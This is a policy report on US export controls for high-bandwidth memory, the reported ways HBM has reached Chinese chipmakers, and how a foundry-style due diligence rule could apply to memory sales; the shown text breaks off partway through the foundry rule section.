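# Due Diligence Rules for Sales of High-Bandwidth Memory: Limiting Buyers to Known Makers of AI Chips

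## High-bandwidth memory and the export controls on it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory chips that sits beside a processor in the same package and feeds it data far faster than ordinary memory can. Almost every advanced AI chip depends on it. Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make HBM in volume, and since December 2024 the United States has required a licence to send it to China. Chinese chipmakers have reportedly still obtained stacks that firms in other countries bought. One proposal would require memory makers to vet their customers and sell HBM only to known, legitimate producers of high-end AI chips. How much this would change depends on existing American law, which requires rather little of a seller when the buyer is outside China and has no Chinese parent company.

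### What a stack is and why AI chips need it

The layers of a stack are DRAM dies, small pieces of silicon that hold the same kind of working memory a laptop uses. The memory maker stacks them on a base die, which manages the flow of data between memory and processor, and connects the layers with vertical copper wires through the silicon. The HBM4 standard of April 2025 allows up to 16 memory dies in a stack 775 micrometres tall, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, an illustrated guide to chip packaging. A foundry such as TSMC, or a packaging house (a contractor that assembles and tests chips), then places several stacks and a processor side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The memory and processor are separate products until this step, which combines them into a co-packaged chip.

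HBM stacks are fast because they have many data lines. A DDR5 memory module has 64 data lines and moves 51.2 gigabytes per second (GB/s). An HBM4 stack has 2,048 lines, each carrying up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of 2,048 GB/s, or 40 times as much. A circuit board cannot fit that many lines to a chip because its wires are too wide and too far apart, so the memory has to be in the same package as the chip.

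A rough calculation shows why AI chips need high-bandwidth memory. If a language model has 100 gigabytes of parameters (the numbers it learned in training), uses all of them at every step and serves a single user, the processor has to read all 100 gigabytes to produce each word or word fragment. That would take about two seconds with one DDR5 module and about a twentieth of a second with one HBM4 stack, and an AI chip typically carries several stacks. A faster processor would not speed up the DDR5 case, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

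Older generations of HBM still matter because a chipmaker that cannot get the newest memory can build a usable AI chip with the previous generation. An "E" after the number marks a faster version. HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E all have 1,024 data lines per stack and differ mainly in speed; HBM4 doubled the number of lines. Memory makers built the base die in an ordinary DRAM process up to HBM3E, and from HBM4 onwards TSMC offers a logic process for it, as Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026) reports from a TSMC workshop. For custom versions of HBM4E, TSMC has proposed a still finer process that would let designers put the memory controller into the base die. This matters because the export rules distinguish between memory and processors.

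### Three makers and four main customers

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, counts HBM as one of three bottlenecks that have constrained AI chip production since 2023. The other two are advanced logic wafers and CoWoS, the TSMC process that mounts processor and memory on an interposer. The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says* reports that all three memory makers were warning of limited supply in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

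HBM has nearly as few buyers as sellers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the HBM supply in 2025, by value. The same four took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, which also go into phones and personal computers. Purchases of HBM4, the newest generation, have been even more concentrated. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that his company was the only buyer.

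Epoch used a model to estimate the figure of over 90%, since outsiders can't see the purchase orders. For supply, it started from Micron's public estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It shifted the window by about eight weeks, because memory goes into a chip roughly that long before the chip ships, and arrived at $31.6 billion. For demand, Epoch used each company's revenue to infer how many chips it had sold, multiplied by the memory in each chip, and added an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. An error in the assumed prices or product mix would directly affect the result. Epoch thinks it has probably understated the consumption of Google and Amazon, whose inventories it left out.

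If the estimate is right, everyone else shared less than a tenth of the supply, worth at most about $3.2 billion. Not all of that went to smaller chip designers, since Epoch AI warns that its "Other" category, for supply it could not assign to the four, can include several different things. A rule about unknown buyers would mostly affect sales in this remainder. Its share of supply is probably larger when measured in stacks than in dollars, because older generations sell for less and the four large designers buy mainly the newer ones.

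All this makes HBM a convenient point of control. A stack is a separate product with its own invoice, and the chip designer must have it weeks before the chip is finished. Three sellers can observe practically every first sale. Most of what they sell goes to companies whose identity nobody disputes, so close scrutiny would fall on a small part of the trade. But HBM is a standard part, which weakens it as a control point. The industry body JEDEC publishes the specifications, and a stack that fits one firm's processor will fit any other processor with a matching interface. Once a stack leaves the first buyer's possession, nothing about the memory itself ties it to the chip that buyer ordered it for.

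### American export controls and foreign-made memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR has a control list that sorts goods into numbered entries, and for each entry it lists the destinations for which a seller needs a government licence. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within one country when the user or use changes. BIS announces in advance whether it will review licence applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. A licence exception lets a firm that meets set conditions proceed without applying.

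BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Country Group D:5 lists the arms-embargoed countries, including China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS names Macau separately in its chip rules. Groups D:1 and D:4 are wider and cover countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns.

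Two of the three HBM makers are Korean, so an American rule that covered only exports from the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to some products made abroad. Such a product falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a direct product. The destination or the customer must also be one the rule covers. KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu* reported in December 2024 that South Korea's trade ministry immediately accepted that the rule could cover Korean memory, noting that most of the world's chipmakers use American technology, software and equipment. BIS goes further in a related rule on chipmaking equipment, which presumes that every integrated circuit comes from a plant with at least one qualifying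 American tool.

The United States has enforced its export controls on goods shipped from other countries. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Bosch had exported the goods from outside the United States, and they were subject to the EAR only because of the foreign direct product rule.

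Many of these duties depend on what the seller knows. The EAR defines "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does, to include both positive knowledge of a fact and awareness of a high probability that the fact exists or will come about. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A memory maker therefore cannot protect itself by declining to investigate a suspicious customer.

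BIS's general guidance tells exporters to watch for red flags, which are signs of possible diversion such as an order that makes no sense for the customer's business, and to resolve them before shipping. If there are no red flags and no specific rule demands more, a memory maker may ordinarily accept what a customer says about itself and its plans. The proposal would reverse this default by barring sales to an unfamiliar buyer until the seller had established that the buyer really makes AI chips.

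### What entry 3A090.c covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, an interim final rule of December 2024. BIS's reason was that China's home-grown AI chips rely on imported HBM, so cutting off the memory would slow China's effort to make them. The rule took effect on 2 December, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. In the month before the restrictions began, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips, probably worth over $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

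Until then entry 3A090 on the control list had dealt with processors, in paragraphs .a and .b. BIS added a paragraph, 3A090.c, for HBM sold on its own. The test is "memory bandwidth density":

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package (GB/s) ÷ its area (mm²)

The entry covers any memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard for HBM. An HBM2E stack with 1,024 data lines, each running at 3.6 gigabits per second, has a bandwidth of about 460 GB/s. It covers about 110 square millimetres, which gives about 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre, roughly twice the threshold. BIS stated that every HBM stack in production in late 2024 exceeded the threshold. A device with the 51.2 GB/s bandwidth of a DDR5 module would exceed it only if the device covered less than 26 square millimetres.

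BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth to block an easy workaround. If it had limited GB/s per stack, a chip designer could have used more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Halving a stack halves both its bandwidth and its area, so its bandwidth density doesn't change.

The margin has widened with each generation. The last column below gives the area a stack would need for its density to drop to the threshold. The HBM4 row uses the speed in the standard, and the HBM4E row uses TSMC's target.

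| Generation | Data lines | Speed per line (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 230 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 | 614 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| HBM4E | 2,048 | 16 | 4,096 | 2,048 |

When a stack is sold inside a package, the definition requires the seller to use the area of the package. A single HBM2E stack in a package 16 millimetres square would therefore have a bandwidth of 460 gigabytes per second divided by 256 square millimetres, or about 1.8, which on a literal reading is outside the entry. A determined shipper could use oversized packages to exploit this, but a single old stack in such a package has no obvious commercial purpose, so a shipment of them should look strange to an inspector, and newer generations would need impractically large packages.

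A seller needs a licence to send goods covered by 3A090.c to, or move them within, Macau or any country in group D:5. BIS applies a presumption of approval if the recipient is a local operation of a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside those places, and a presumption of denial otherwise. A narrow exception, License Exception HBM, covers some less advanced stacks shipped to packaging sites. Until 31 December 2026, a temporary general licence also permits certain shipments to Chinese plants for products whose users are elsewhere, to give companies time to adjust.

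The same rule also targeted China's ability to make its own HBM. BIS had defined "advanced-node" DRAM by the spacing of features on the chip, which missed HBM because manufacturers can add capacity by stacking dies without shrinking those features. The new definition uses the area of the memory cell or the amount of memory per square millimetre. BIS also added tools for producing HBM to its equipment lists. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* counts the updated lists among that month's main changes.

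### Memory inside a finished chip

Under a technical note, entry 3A090.c does not cover co-packaged chips that contain both HBM and logic and whose "dominant function" is processing. BIS reasoned that such a chip already has its own controls. If the processor is powerful enough, the chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, and a separate control on the memory inside would add nothing.

That holds for strong processors. The two processor entries depend on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and on how much of that performance the chip packs into each square millimetre. A processor with a total below 1,600 falls under neither entry. If HBM is attached to a processor that weak, and processing counts as the dominant function, the package falls outside all three paragraphs of 3A090. It can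 then go to China with no licence under that entry, though other controls, such as those on blacklisted companies, may still apply. BIS accepted some of this on purpose, observing that HBM sometimes ends up in consumer electronics of no concern for advanced AI. But its explanation of the note gives no test for which function dominates and sets no condition on how easily the memory could be removed, so a seller could attach expensive memory to a cheap processor just to avoid the licence requirement.

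BIS did use the note to close one loophole. Every HBM stack has a base die, which is a logic chip, so a seller might have argued that each stack is itself a co-packaged chip. The note therefore keeps control of HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as a control interface and contains the circuitry for sending and receiving signals. This works as long as base dies only pass data along, but it will work less well as they take on other functions. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Samsung presented a roadmap that adds computing to the memory and eventually stacks DRAM directly on top of the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*. The "dominant function" of such products could be open to real dispute.

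HBM can also reach China openly, inside powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other limits, the rule requires total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, about what five HBM3E stacks deliver at full speed, and caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number that go to customers in the United States. Representative John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House China committee, largely praised the rule but complained that chips bound for China contained HBM3E that American customers could have used.

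The two policies are less contradictory than they look. A Chinese buyer of H200s gets finished processors of known performance, and BIS can limit how many are sold. A memory stack sold separately lets a Chinese designer complete its own processor, which is what BIS set out to prevent.

### Sales to buyers outside China

Under the 2024 rule, a memory maker needs no licence to sell HBM to a new customer in Taiwan, South Korea or Southeast Asia if the customer has no parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS left HBM out of the paragraph that requires licences for other 3A090 items across groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and gave it a narrower requirement covering only Macau and D:5. BIS also added a note explaining that HBM may go to a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 under the designation "No License Required", provided that no end-use, end-user or embargo rule prevents it.

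| Buyer of loose HBM stacks | Licence under the 2024 rule | How BIS treats an application |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Taiwanese or American company's plant in China | Yes, unless an exception applies | Presumption of approval |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, if the seller has "knowledge" | Presumption of denial |
| Taiwanese, Korean or Malaysian company with no D:5 or Macau parent | No | None needed |

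The definition of knowledge matters for the Malaysian subsidiary. Outside China, the licence requirement applies only when the seller knows, in the broad legal sense, that the stacks are for an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In November 2026 BIS declared that the words "for an entity" had always covered a company of concern that buys indirectly, as well as one that receives the goods, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The statement concerned advanced computing hardware in general, but the reading should also apply to HBM, because the HBM provision is in the same part of the regulations and uses the same phrase. A Taiwanese firm that orders stacks on behalf of a Chinese chip designer would then need a licence, and so would a seller who had good reason to know about the arrangement. If the seller notices nothing odd,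 the sale goes through as before.

BIS's actions on advanced chips since the 2024 rule have dealt mainly with processors, data centres or the firms that design and make chips. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) set customer checks for foundries and packaging houses. The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, but BIS never enforced it. The January 2026 rule concerned finished chips. In May 2026, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are. Its examples were items under 3A090.a and .b, and it did not mention .c.

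The latest action's effect on HBM is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added two requirements that might seem to apply to HBM. One concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It does not apply to loose stacks, because it covers items in 3A090 "other than 3A090.c", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The other requires a licence to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers at high risk of diversion, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller files monthly reports.

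Whether this second requirement covers HBM matters because Malaysia and Singapore are important places for assembling and trading chips. The National Law Review refers only to "specified" items. Holland & Knight describe the rule as covering items in entry 3A090 without specifying a paragraph, but they describe the data-centre control the same way, and that control definitely excludes HBM, so their description doesn't settle the question. The structure of the regulations suggests that HBM is excluded, because BIS put the five countries into paragraph 742.6(a)(6)(iii), from which it had removed HBM in 2024. Unless the November amendments also undid that removal, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent can still buy stacks without a licence. A cautious seller would want BIS to confirm this in writing.

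There is no such doubt about Taiwan and South Korea, since neither is among the five countries. In December 2026, a firm there with no parent in Macau or a D:5 country can buy loose HBM without a licence, as it could two years earlier, so long as the seller does not know of a forbidden user or use. The rules for processors are now stricter. Under the November rule, a foundry or packaging house needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere if their designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". BIS has not created a similar status for companies that buy the memory.

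## How restricted memory has reached Chinese chipmakers

Korean memory has ended up in Chinese AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found parts from Samsung and SK hynix, as well as an older generation of HBM. But a teardown doesn't show when the maker sold a memory stack or to whom. Whether a check on the customer would have helped depends on both facts, which differ between channels.

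| Channel | First buyer | Earliest warning | Could a check on the buyer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling before the controls | Chinese companies, some probably buying for Huawei | Orders far beyond the buyer's own chip output | Only the purchases for Huawei |
| Design-services firm (alleged in 2025) | Faraday, through Samsung's distributor | Costly memory for a cheap processor | Yes, if the seller asked about the chip and the final client |
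| Front company (reported in 2026) | A designer of processors with no real market | A processor too weak to need HBM3E | Yes |
| Salvage, surplus and leaks | Genuine chip companies | A cancelled project with memory left over | No, only follow-up after the sale |

### Stockpiling before the controls

Chinese companies got most of their foreign HBM by buying it before US export controls took effect. Huawei, Baidu and various start-ups began buying early in 2024, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year, according to a source quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. AI Frontiers calculates that the US government had signalled the controls for nine months before announcing them.

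*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that China acquired 13 million stacks in all. It estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including the 7 million from the last month before the deadline, and that the other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes. AI Frontiers reaches the same total but credits all of it to Samsung, so the two accounts agree on the last month's purchases but differ on who supplied the earlier ones.

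Samsung dominated this trade because it had memory to spare. Patel and colleagues explain that it had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips and sold to Chinese customers instead. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK hynix had Nvidia as a major customer, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). This is a problem for any rule that relies on a seller's judgement, because the seller with the most unsold stock has the strongest reason not to ask questions. That reason is probably weaker in the shortage of 2026, because a memory maker can turn away a doubtful customer and sell the same stacks to an established one.

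Most of the stockpiling was lawful, and a rule limiting sales to known makers of AI chips would not have prevented it, because Chinese chip designers would have qualified as buyers. Only a ban on sales to China could have stopped it, and the buyers were hurrying to purchase before such a ban took effect. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that Washington give much less notice of future controls.

Purchases on Huawei's behalf differ because American restrictions on supplying Huawei date from 2020. Patel and colleagues believe that some of Samsung's Chinese customers passed their stock to Huawei. The think tank CSIS, as cited by the market research firm TrendForce, suggests that much of Huawei's stockpile may have come from Samsung through shell companies. If so, Samsung could have checked who owned each customer and whether that customer could plausibly use so much memory.

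The quantities were large. An Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 875,000 chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2024. A seller that compared each order with the customer's own chip output would have seen the mismatch. But every Chinese buyer expected a ban and had an innocent reason to order years of supply at once, so checking ownership would have revealed more than checking quantity.

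This channel closed on 31 December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used much of the stockpile in 2025 and assumes in its model that the rest runs out in 2026. The Samsung memory was also mostly HBM2E, which does not suit Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. Chinese chipmakers have therefore been running short of old memory just as their designs began to need newer kinds.

### The CoAsia and Faraday allegations

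In April 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* alleged that Samsung's HBM was still reaching China, now by way of Taiwan. The account involves three companies besides Samsung:

- CoAsia Electronics, which SemiAnalysis describes as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, sold HBM2E stacks to Faraday.
- Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms, ordered the memory and supplied a cheap processor to go with it.
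- SPIL, a packaging house, joined the two in one package for Faraday.

Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where other companies could recover the memory, according to the SemiAnalysis passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. SemiAnalysis thought the shipments were technically legal because BIS excludes co-packaged chips from the HBM entry. But TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* argues that a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory can hardly pass the "dominant function" test.

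Faraday denied breaking any export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover an HBM unit from such a package, as TechRadar recounts. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce (2025), was also sceptical at the time, calling the reuse of recovered memory unrealistic given the speeds AI processors demand. But dealers told The Information in 2026 that workshops in Shenzhen routinely recover stacks, though with many failures. Their account weakens the technical part of Faraday's defence but doesn't establish whether Faraday's own packages ended up in such a workshop.

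By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed the diversion had stopped. They had disclosed it privately in late January and publicly later, and the companies' revenues had since returned to normal. They also warned that other sources might exist. Revenue is only indirect evidence. A rise and fall would fit a diversion that ended, but it would also fit one large ordinary order, and it would not show whether the business had moved to another firm. AI Frontiers reported the same judgement in February 2026 but still considered further diversion likely. It urged BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules.

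If the allegation is right, CoAsia had the first chance to notice. Faraday was an established business, so a check that it existed and designed chips would have found nothing wrong. CoAsia needed to ask which client the chip was for, what the chip did and where the finished product would go. The processor was made on a 16-nanometre process, which proves little by itself, since Nvidia's Tesla P100 of 2016 combined HBM with a processor of that generation. By 2025, however, a new product that put expensive memory beside a cheap processor needed an explanation. Samsung could have asked the same questions only if CoAsia, its distributor, passed on the customer's name and plans, so a duty to check only the memory maker's direct buyer would have covered CoAsia but not Faraday.

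SPIL was better placed to judge the product because it handled both the processor and the memory. In their September account, Patel and colleagues describe the processors as non-functional, a stronger claim than the April description of them as "cheap". A packaging house that tested such a package would have found working memory next to a processor that did not work, and it is hard to think of a legitimate customer for that combination.

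Under the existing rule, whether CoAsia needed a licence depended on what it knew about the final customer. It might learn this later from an allegation in the press, but at the time of the first order it had to find out for itself. The proposed rule would have let CoAsia sell to Faraday only if Faraday were a known maker of high-end AI chips or named a client that was.

### A design firm said to exist to order memory

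On 2 November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar trade in newer memory. Its central figure, who speaks Chinese and Korean and has worked in the Korean chip industry, owns what looks like an ordinary chip-design firm. TechRadar recounts that the firm's processors are too weak for any data centre to buy, but they give it a reason to order HBM3E in volume. Packaging houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join the memory to the processors. After the packages reach China, workshops remove the memory stacks and discard the rest.

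The main buyers are reportedly Huawei's customers rather than Huawei. Huawei cannot buy from the Korean makers and has told some customers who ordered its AI chips to find the memory themselves, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*. Huawei has also told some of them that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will contain a good deal of Samsung and SK hynix memory. If this is accurate, demand will come from many companies, each looking for its own supplier.

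A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. Samsung was asking about $700 for an HBM4 stack in February 2026, 20–30% more than for HBM3E, according to PC Gamer's *And I thought DDR5 prices were bad*. That implies an HBM3E price of $540 to $580 for legitimate buyers, about a seventh of the reported price in China, unless ordinary prices have risen a great deal since.

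Reuters had reported something similar in September 2026. Three of its own sources, all familiar with Chinese chip prices, said that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on grey-market HBM and typically paid several times what buyers elsewhere did. Huawei had raised the indicated price of the Ascend 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), and Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised prices. This supports the claim that scarce memory sells at a large premium in China, but it does not confirm the story about the design firm.

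The $4,000 figure is probably not what Chinese chipmakers pay on average. Huawei has not disclosed how many stacks the 950DT carries, but an AI chip needs six to eight. At $4,000 each, those would cost $24,000 to $32,000, or 64–86% of the card's price, leaving little for the processor, the packaging and Huawei's profit. Huawei presumably gets much of its memory for less, and the top price may apply to small lots that its customers buy for themselves. A broker also has an interest in quoting a high price.

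The rest of the story also needs caution, because it relies heavily on anonymous dealers and, as TechRadar notes, gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many such design firms there are, or whether this one bought from a memory maker or a distributor. The owner told The Information that several other dealers now use his route, and that he plans to sell most of his stake next year because he expects tougher enforcement. The earlier Faraday allegations involve much the same method, which makes the account more believable, but SemiAnalysis's evidence on that case was also indirect.

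SK hynix responded that it complies fully with American and South Korean export controls and has not supplied Huawei since the American restrictions of 2020, SBS reported. However, The Information's sources describe sales to an intermediary rather than to Huawei, and a memory maker could supply an intermediary without dealing with Huawei at all. At the time of the early coverage, Samsung had not commented directly, and neither BIS nor the South Korean government had commented publicly, according to TechRadar. Later in November, The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* reported that both Korean companies might face stricter checks on end users and reexports because of a separate controversy over Nvidia's shipments, though Washington had announced no new restrictions in connection with it.

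A rule limiting sales to known AI chip makers would restrict this channel more than any other. The firm has no product that anyone wants, so it could not show a record of selling high-end AI chips. The memory maker or distributor could have spotted the problem in the first order by comparing the memory with the processor. A weak processor cannot use data as fast as an HBM3E stack delivers it, so its designer would normally choose cheaper memory. The packaging house could have made the same comparison when the parts arrived.

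A check that asked only whether the customer designs chips would probably fail, because a reseller could use its profits to set up a convincing front. At the reported prices, a firm that bought a stack of HBM3E for $580 and sold it for $4,000 would gain about $3,400 before the costs of packaging, breakage and middlemen. On 10,000 stacks that is about $34 million, enough to pay for an office, engineers and a real but useless processor, so the firm could truthfully say that it designs chips.

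### Salvage, surplus and leaks from genuine buyers

Some memory on the Chinese market came from buyers that would have passed any reasonable check. Brokers also sell stacks from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from manufacturers that cancelled or cut back their projects, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian account of the same investigation. Another source for the Shenzhen broker was contacts he made while working at a chip company, who could draw memory out of Samsung's and SK hynix's legitimate supply chains, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*.

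The maker of salvaged memory can't usefully intervene, because it sold the stack legitimately to Nvidia or another designer years earlier. The data-centre operator that retires the accelerator and the dealer that takes it away might notice something, but a duty on memory sales would not apply to either of them.

Salvage is probably a minor source of the newest memory. China has a busy trade in used Nvidia cards, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* describes buyers who refit whole A100 and H100 cards to run AI models. The A100 carries HBM2E and the H100 carries HBM3, so neither yields the HBM3E that now sells for $4,000. Dealers would also probably strip mostly broken cards, since working ones are useful whole.

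The seller has a better chance of keeping surplus stock from reaching China. A cancelled project can leave a chip designer with memory stacks it cannot use, which are worth several times what it paid if they reach China. The signs appear after the sale, when the customer stops ordering or the launch date passes without a chip. The packaging company may find out sooner if the customer withdraws its booking after the memory has arrived. A memory maker could require customers by contract to report a cancellation and offer the stacks back before selling them to anyone else. In a shortage, the memory maker could easily resell them.

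Leaks from inside a working supply chain are harder to spot because the customer is real, the project continues and the chips get made. The only trace is that the customer, or the firm packaging its chips, receives more memory stacks than the finished chips, rejects and remaining stock account for.

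## The US due diligence rule for chip foundries

Since January 2025, the United States has required chip foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip until a company that BIS trusts vouches for it. An HBM rule could copy much of this system, including its lists of trusted companies, its customer vetting form and its quarterly reports. But BIS designed the system to find powerful processors, and the memory smuggling reported in 2025 and 2026 relied on weak ones.

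### The Sophgo case

The foundry due diligence rule followed a serious failure at TSMC. Processor dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. In a letter to BIS quoted in the article, Representative John Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* presents the rule as a response to Chinese firms ordering this way, through shell companies and intermediary design firms.

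The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons why a foundry could make such a mistake. A customer may lie about what its chip can do. The foundry may have the design file, but its contract may forbid it to analyse the file, and performance is hard to judge from the design alone. If another company does the packaging, the foundry never sees the finished product. A customer could then order a die that looks harmless by itself and have that company build it into something much more powerful.

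From October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as a red flag if the product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag didn't cover, could also exceed the performance limits. The 2025 rule therefore relies on two facts that suppliers can check themselves: the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging house can work out together.

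BIS also blacklisted 16 companies when it issued the rule, partly because it saw a risk that they would divert goods to Huawei, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). Unlike a blacklist, the presumption also applies to customers that BIS has not identified.

### The presumption and the three ways to rebut it

The rule covers logic chips that a foundry makes on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, and any logic chip with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. When a foundry or packaging house exports, reexports or transfers one, it must presume that the chip falls under entry 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. Entry 3A090.a covers the most powerful processors, which have a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is also high enough. If the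 company cannot rebut the presumption, it needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world.

The presumption binds only foundries and packaging houses, not distributors, chip designers or memory makers. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry ships dies to a designer or a packaging house, because it does not apply to several categories of finished computer equipment.

A foundry cannot rebut the presumption with an ordinary customer's word. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides on the rule, lists three ways to do it:

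| Route | Who gives the assurance | What the assurance must show |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | An "approved" or "authorized" chip designer | Performance too low for 3A090.a |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, packaging outside Macau and the D:5 countries | Transistor count below the limit |
| Packaging by a trusted contractor | An approved packaging house | Transistor count below the limit |

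An approved designer is one that BIS has vetted and publicly listed. Authorised status was originally much easier to get. A designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which contain close American allies and partners such as South Korea, and had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It also had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Both approved and authorised designers supply a datasheet or statement of the chip's performance, which the foundry can rely on.

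This route does not work for powerful chips such as Nvidia's leading data-centre processors, because their designers cannot truthfully declare that they fall below the limits. For such chips BIS provides a separate licence exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers shipments for development and production to private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A foundry can use it for a 3A090.a chip only if the designer is approved or authorised.

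The two packaging routes depend on a limit of 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, BIS set higher limits of 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 onwards. The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit would drop back to 30 billion that year, which BIS presumably did not intend. As of December 2026, neither increase has begun, so packages with and without HBM face the same limit.

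To estimate the number of transistors, a company multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

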